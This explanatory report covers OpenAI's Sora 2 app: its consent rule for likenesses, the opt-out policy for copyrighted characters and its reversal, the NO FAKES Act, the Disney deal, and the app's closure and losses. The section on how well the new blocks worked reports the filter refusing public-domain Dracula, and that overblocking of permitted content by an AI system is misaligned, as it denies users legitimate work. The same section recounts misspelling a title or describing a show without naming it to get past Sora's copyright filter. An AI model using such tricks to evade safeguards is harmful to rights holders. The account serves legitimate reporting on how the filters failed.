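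*Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, argues that OpenAI's approach leaves individuals and estates to "scour the internet" for misuse and ask for its removal. That slightly overstates the burden, since an estate could ask OpenAI to exclude a person altogether instead of reporting each clip. It still had to discover the problem first, and by then the clips might have spread to other platforms. The grandchildren of a half-forgotten film actor may not have the staff or famous name that King's estate has.

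### The NO FAKES Act

Altman said in the Cranston statement that OpenAI had been "an early supporter of the NO FAKES Act" (the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act). One of the bill's lead sponsors is Senator Marsha Blackburn, who asked Altman in 2023 to commit to not training on songwriters' work without consent. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the current version, introduced on 20 May 2026, is the fourth in about three years.

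The bill would give everyone in the US, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, which state laws now protect unevenly. People and companies that made or distributed an unauthorised digital replica could be liable (Donaldson, 2026). Online platforms would have to take down replicas that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

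These duties concern replicas, which are output, so OpenAI could support the bill without giving up its claim that training is fair use. The support still matters, because a company that runs a video generator would face legal risk under such a law. But OpenAI had already adopted the kind of consent rule Altman was backing, and Blackburn had asked him for a different one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Opponents make much the same free-speech argument that OpenAI made about historical figures. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The foundation supports OpenAI on fair use in the Times case but disagrees with it on this bill.

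On 30 September 2026, a year to the day after Sora 2 appeared, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, but now said it was not ready and asked whether it might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working on it with Blackburn. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

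## Copyrighted characters in Sora 2: the opt-out rule, its reversal and the promise of payment

OpenAI required a living person's permission before Sora 2 could show their face, but it let users put a cartoon character in a video unless the character's owner had objected. The Wall Street Journal reported the rule for characters on 29 September 2025, the day before the launch. According to Reuters, OpenAI had started telling studios and talent agencies about it only in the previous week.

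Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that OpenAI refused blanket opt-out requests covering everything a studio or artist owned. Owners therefore had to list their characters and other works separately.

The rule also reversed an earlier policy. When OpenAI previewed the first Sora in February 2024, it said it would reject prompts for celebrities' faces or other people's intellectual property. Nineteen months later it still blocked celebrities who had not agreed to appear but had dropped the ban on copyrighted characters.

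### What users made

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* described clips in the app of Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a pharmacy, SpongeBob as Hitler denouncing the "scourge of fish ruining Bikini Bottom", and a pixel-perfect scene from *The Simpsons* that the show never made. Barkin's (2025) *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* described a clip that put Ronald McDonald on the dating show *Love Is Blind*. The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reported that the model could generate full episodes of *South Park*. Because clips were ten seconds long, a full episode would have required joining a great many of them.

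A user might defend a video of Ronald McDonald looking for love as parody, but an imitation *Simpsons* scene would be harder to defend. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley expected "a lot of the videos" of cartoon characters to infringe copyright, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). CNBC's headline quoted "I hope Nintendo doesn't sue us", a line from a clip of a synthetic Altman standing among Pokémon. Altman had let the app use his face, but he did not say this himself.

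According to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, talent agencies told The Hollywood Reporter that OpenAI had been "purposely misleading" and had told some rights holders they would have to opt out and others the opposite. One unnamed agency executive said that people compared notes and realised "we're all hearing different things". The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* attributed the conflicting assurances to Altman personally, while Futurism attributed them to the company. Both articles summarised the same Hollywood Reporter story, so they don't corroborate each other.

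In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, described a "thoughtful, deliberative process" in which the company consulted rights holders before and after the launch. His account doesn't contradict the agencies, since OpenAI could have consulted widely and still given inconsistent answers.

### Altman's post of 3 October

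Three days after the launch, Altman announced two changes in his blog post *Sora update #1*. The first would give rights holders control over characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". The second was a plan to share revenue with them.

The words "similar to" did not make clear what would happen if an owner said nothing. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would "let rightsholders decide how to proceed", which could describe either an opt-in or an opt-out rule. Bloomberg Law reported a switch to opt-in, while eWeek headlined its story *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. When eWeek published the story on 6 October, OpenAI was blocking characters from Disney, which had opted out, but users could still generate many others.

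Altman said the first change was a response to rights holders, many of whom were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He said the second was due to cost. Users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, and the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". It would then "try sharing some of this revenue" with owners who wanted users to generate their characters. The app was free at the time, so OpenAI had not yet earned most of the revenue he was offering to share.

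Altman did not use the word "copyright" or say that the original rule had been a mistake. He wrote that OpenAI would make "some good decisions and some missteps", but that was a prediction. A company facing copyright suits has a reason not to admit that it had needed permission. He also did not mention training, so a studio that kept its characters out of Sora got no promise that OpenAI would stop training on its films.

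### Altman's later explanations

At OpenAI's developer conference on 6 October, reporters asked Altman why the policy had changed. "It felt more different to images than people expected," he said, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. He also said the company had thought it could slow the app's growth but had failed to do so.

The same week, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that rights holders want tighter restrictions on video than on still images because video feels more lifelike and has more emotional force. He added that OpenAI still allowed many things in its image generator that it would not allow in video. In his blog post he had said OpenAI would try out approaches in Sora and then apply them consistently across its products, but for the moment rights holders had less control over images than over video.

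Altman may well have been surprised by how the clips felt to watch. But OpenAI probably foresaw that studios would object, because it had promised in 2024 to block other people's characters and had set up an opt-out process before the launch.

Altman said that far more rights holders had contacted him to get their characters into Sora than to keep them out. He predicted that within a year or so, rights holders would be complaining that OpenAI was not putting their content in enough videos. He repeated the idea on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, quoting rights holders as telling him, "My concern is you won't put my character in enough" (Futurism's *Let Them Eat Slop*).

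Altman conceded to Stratechery that he had a "biased sample". The bias could be large, since an owner who wants a deal is more likely to approach OpenAI's chief executive than one who is preparing to sue. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers* (2025) quotes Glenn Pudelka, a copyright lawyer, as saying in mid-October that early signs suggested rights holders "are not opting in". Neither man gave numbers, and both could be right, because an owner might like the idea and still wait to see the terms.

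Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get media coverage. Chang told Bloomberg Law that the episode was "absolutely not a press stunt". The loose rule helped the app get attention, but that doesn't prove OpenAI planned the backlash.

### The replies from Hollywood and Japan

The promise of control "soon" did not satisfy the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said videos infringing its members' work had proliferated, and that preventing this was OpenAI's responsibility and "not rightsholders'" (*MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2*, 2025). SAG-AFTRA argued that owners cannot find every use of their work (MPR News, 2025).

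Rivkin's statement was about Sora's output. Japan's Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy group whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli and the game maker Square Enix, also objected to training. In a written request on 27 October, CODA (2025) asked OpenAI to stop using its members' content for machine learning without permission and to respond sincerely to the members' complaints about Sora's output.

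CODA found that a large portion of Sora 2's videos closely resembled Japanese material, and it concluded that OpenAI had trained on that material. It argued that when a model reproduces specific works, the copying done during training "may constitute copyright infringement" too. Japanese law allows a good deal of copying for data analysis, which is probably why CODA based its claim on the model's output. CODA also rejected the opt-out rule, because Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and letting owners object later does not remove liability.

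Altman had singled out Japan's "remarkable creative output" for praise in his post. His offer of more control over characters partly met CODA's second request but did not address its first.

### How well the new blocks worked

Eight days after the launch, new restrictions had left users struggling to generate much at all, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. The app blocked a request for Dracula hanging out in Paris because of possible "similarity to third-party content", although the character, from Bram Stoker's 1897 novel, is in the public domain. It also blocked Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which is easier to understand because Disney still holds rights in later versions of both characters, though the earliest versions are in the public domain.

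The filters were also too weak. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* later reported that the app refused the prompt "Animal Crossing gameplay". When the reporter asked for a game called "crossing aminal", it produced an accurate imitation of Nintendo's *Animal Crossing: New Leaf*. It also refused to make a clip of the cartoon *American Dad* by name, but made one from a description of a father with a blue suit and a big chin, his children and a grey alien. Both results suggest that OpenAI relied heavily on checking the words in a prompt. Checking the finished video as well would catch more of these imitations, but it would be more expensive.

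Altman had warned on 3 October that some "edge cases" would get through. But scrambling the letters of a title is hardly an edge case, and Sora users were sharing such tricks on Reddit.

As with Bryan Cranston's face, OpenAI was filtering a model that could still generate what it had learned. 404 Media argued that only retraining would solve the problem, which is plausible. Its claim that Sora could not exist without the copyrighted material goes beyond the evidence, because the test did not include a model trained without that material.

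OpenAI did not say when it announced the change whether it would remove the clips people had already made.

### Revenue sharing and the Disney agreement

Altman wrote that OpenAI planned to start sharing revenue "very soon", though working out the exact payment model would take trial and error. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate or formula, or announced a payment to any copyright owner under the plan, before it closed Sora.

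Dividing the money would have been hard. If a user paid for a clip of Pikachu fighting SpongeBob, OpenAI could have split the owners' share equally, by screen time or by how much each character attracted the user, and the choice would favour one owner or another. In April 2025, Altman had raised doubts about how to divide such revenue, The Decoder noted. He also told Stratechery that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making memes for three friends, so some users would have to pay for their videos.

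OpenAI came closest to a public deal on characters in Sora with Disney, one of the companies that had opted out. On 11 December 2025 they announced a three-year agreement covering over 200 characters, including some from Disney's Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* franchises. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Deal That Wasn’t* (2026), the agreement covered only animated, masked or creature characters, which allowed Darth Vader but avoided actors' faces. Users could put the characters in short Sora videos and in ChatGPT's images, and Disney would show a selection of the videos on its streaming service, Disney+. Disney would also become a major OpenAI customer and invest $1 billion in the company.

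Disney would pay OpenAI cash for shares, but for the licence it would receive stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and no cash fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The warrants' worth would depend on OpenAI's value, unlike the share of Sora's revenue that Altman had proposed in October.

Disney also signed because it wanted proof that AI companies would license its characters, as Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. The day before the announcement, it had sent Google a letter accusing the company of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale". The agreement gives Altman's prediction some support, since one of the world's most protective copyright owners did decide it wanted its characters in Sora, though under negotiated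 limits and in return for a stake in OpenAI.

Hollywood's unions objected at once. The Writers Guild of America described the deal as approval for the "theft of our work", SAG-AFTRA said it would monitor how the companies carried it out, and the Animation Guild also raised concerns. The unions' members write, voice and draw the characters, but the studio usually owns the copyright. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that "creators deserve control", but in October 2025 he offered control and revenue to "rightsholders", who at Disney are mostly not the creators.

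Disney never invested the $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had said in December that the deal was still "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" (quoted in Orland's *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* (2026)). In March 2026, a source familiar with the matter told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). Jin and Toonkel also reported that the investment had never gone through, and Ropes & Gray cited reports that the companies had not signed definitive agreements.

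### Closure and costs

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was shutting Sora down. It closed the app on 26 April and ended developers' access on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

In a statement to TechFinitive for *So long, Sora*, OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff the previous week that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Altman praised employees for being willing to make "difficult trade-offs". Jin and Toonkel added that OpenAI needed Sora's chips for products built on a new model, was falling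 behind Anthropic and was preparing to go public.

None of these explanations involved copyright. The new blocks may have contributed indirectly by making the app less fun. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* reported that users complained loudly about them. By January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%, but novelty apps often fade, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the blocks.

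The most widely repeated figures for Sora's finances come from Jin and Toonkel's article in The Wall Street Journal. One unnamed person told them that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Data from the web analytics company Similarweb showed that Sora's worldwide users peaked at about a million, then fell to fewer than 500,000. At the lower user count, the loss comes to more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month.

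This figure is rough because the two numbers may cover different weeks. The Journal also did not say whether it meant daily or monthly users, though Kotaku's *OpenAI’s Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day* gave the peak as "1 million daily users". If the count was monthly, the loss per daily user was higher.

Forbes published a much larger estimate, $15 million a day, in November 2025. As quoted by Windows Central, Forbes assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day, or about 11.3 million videos in total, and multiplied that by $1.30 per video. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* attributes the $1.30 estimate to Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald. Ropes & Gray later repeated the total as an estimate of Sora's operating costs.

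Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the number of users. With 500,000 users instead of 4.5 million, Forbes's method gives about $1.6 million a day, which is not far from the Journal's figure. The Journal's figure is still the better guide to Sora's last months, because its source, though only one person, had knowledge of the business. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, had already called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025.

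OpenAI could have shared revenue while making a loss, but every payment would have increased the loss. There was also very little revenue to share. Ropes & Gray cited an estimate that the app took in about $2.14 million in total from 11.7 million downloads, or around 18 cents per download. That total was roughly what Sora was losing every two days.
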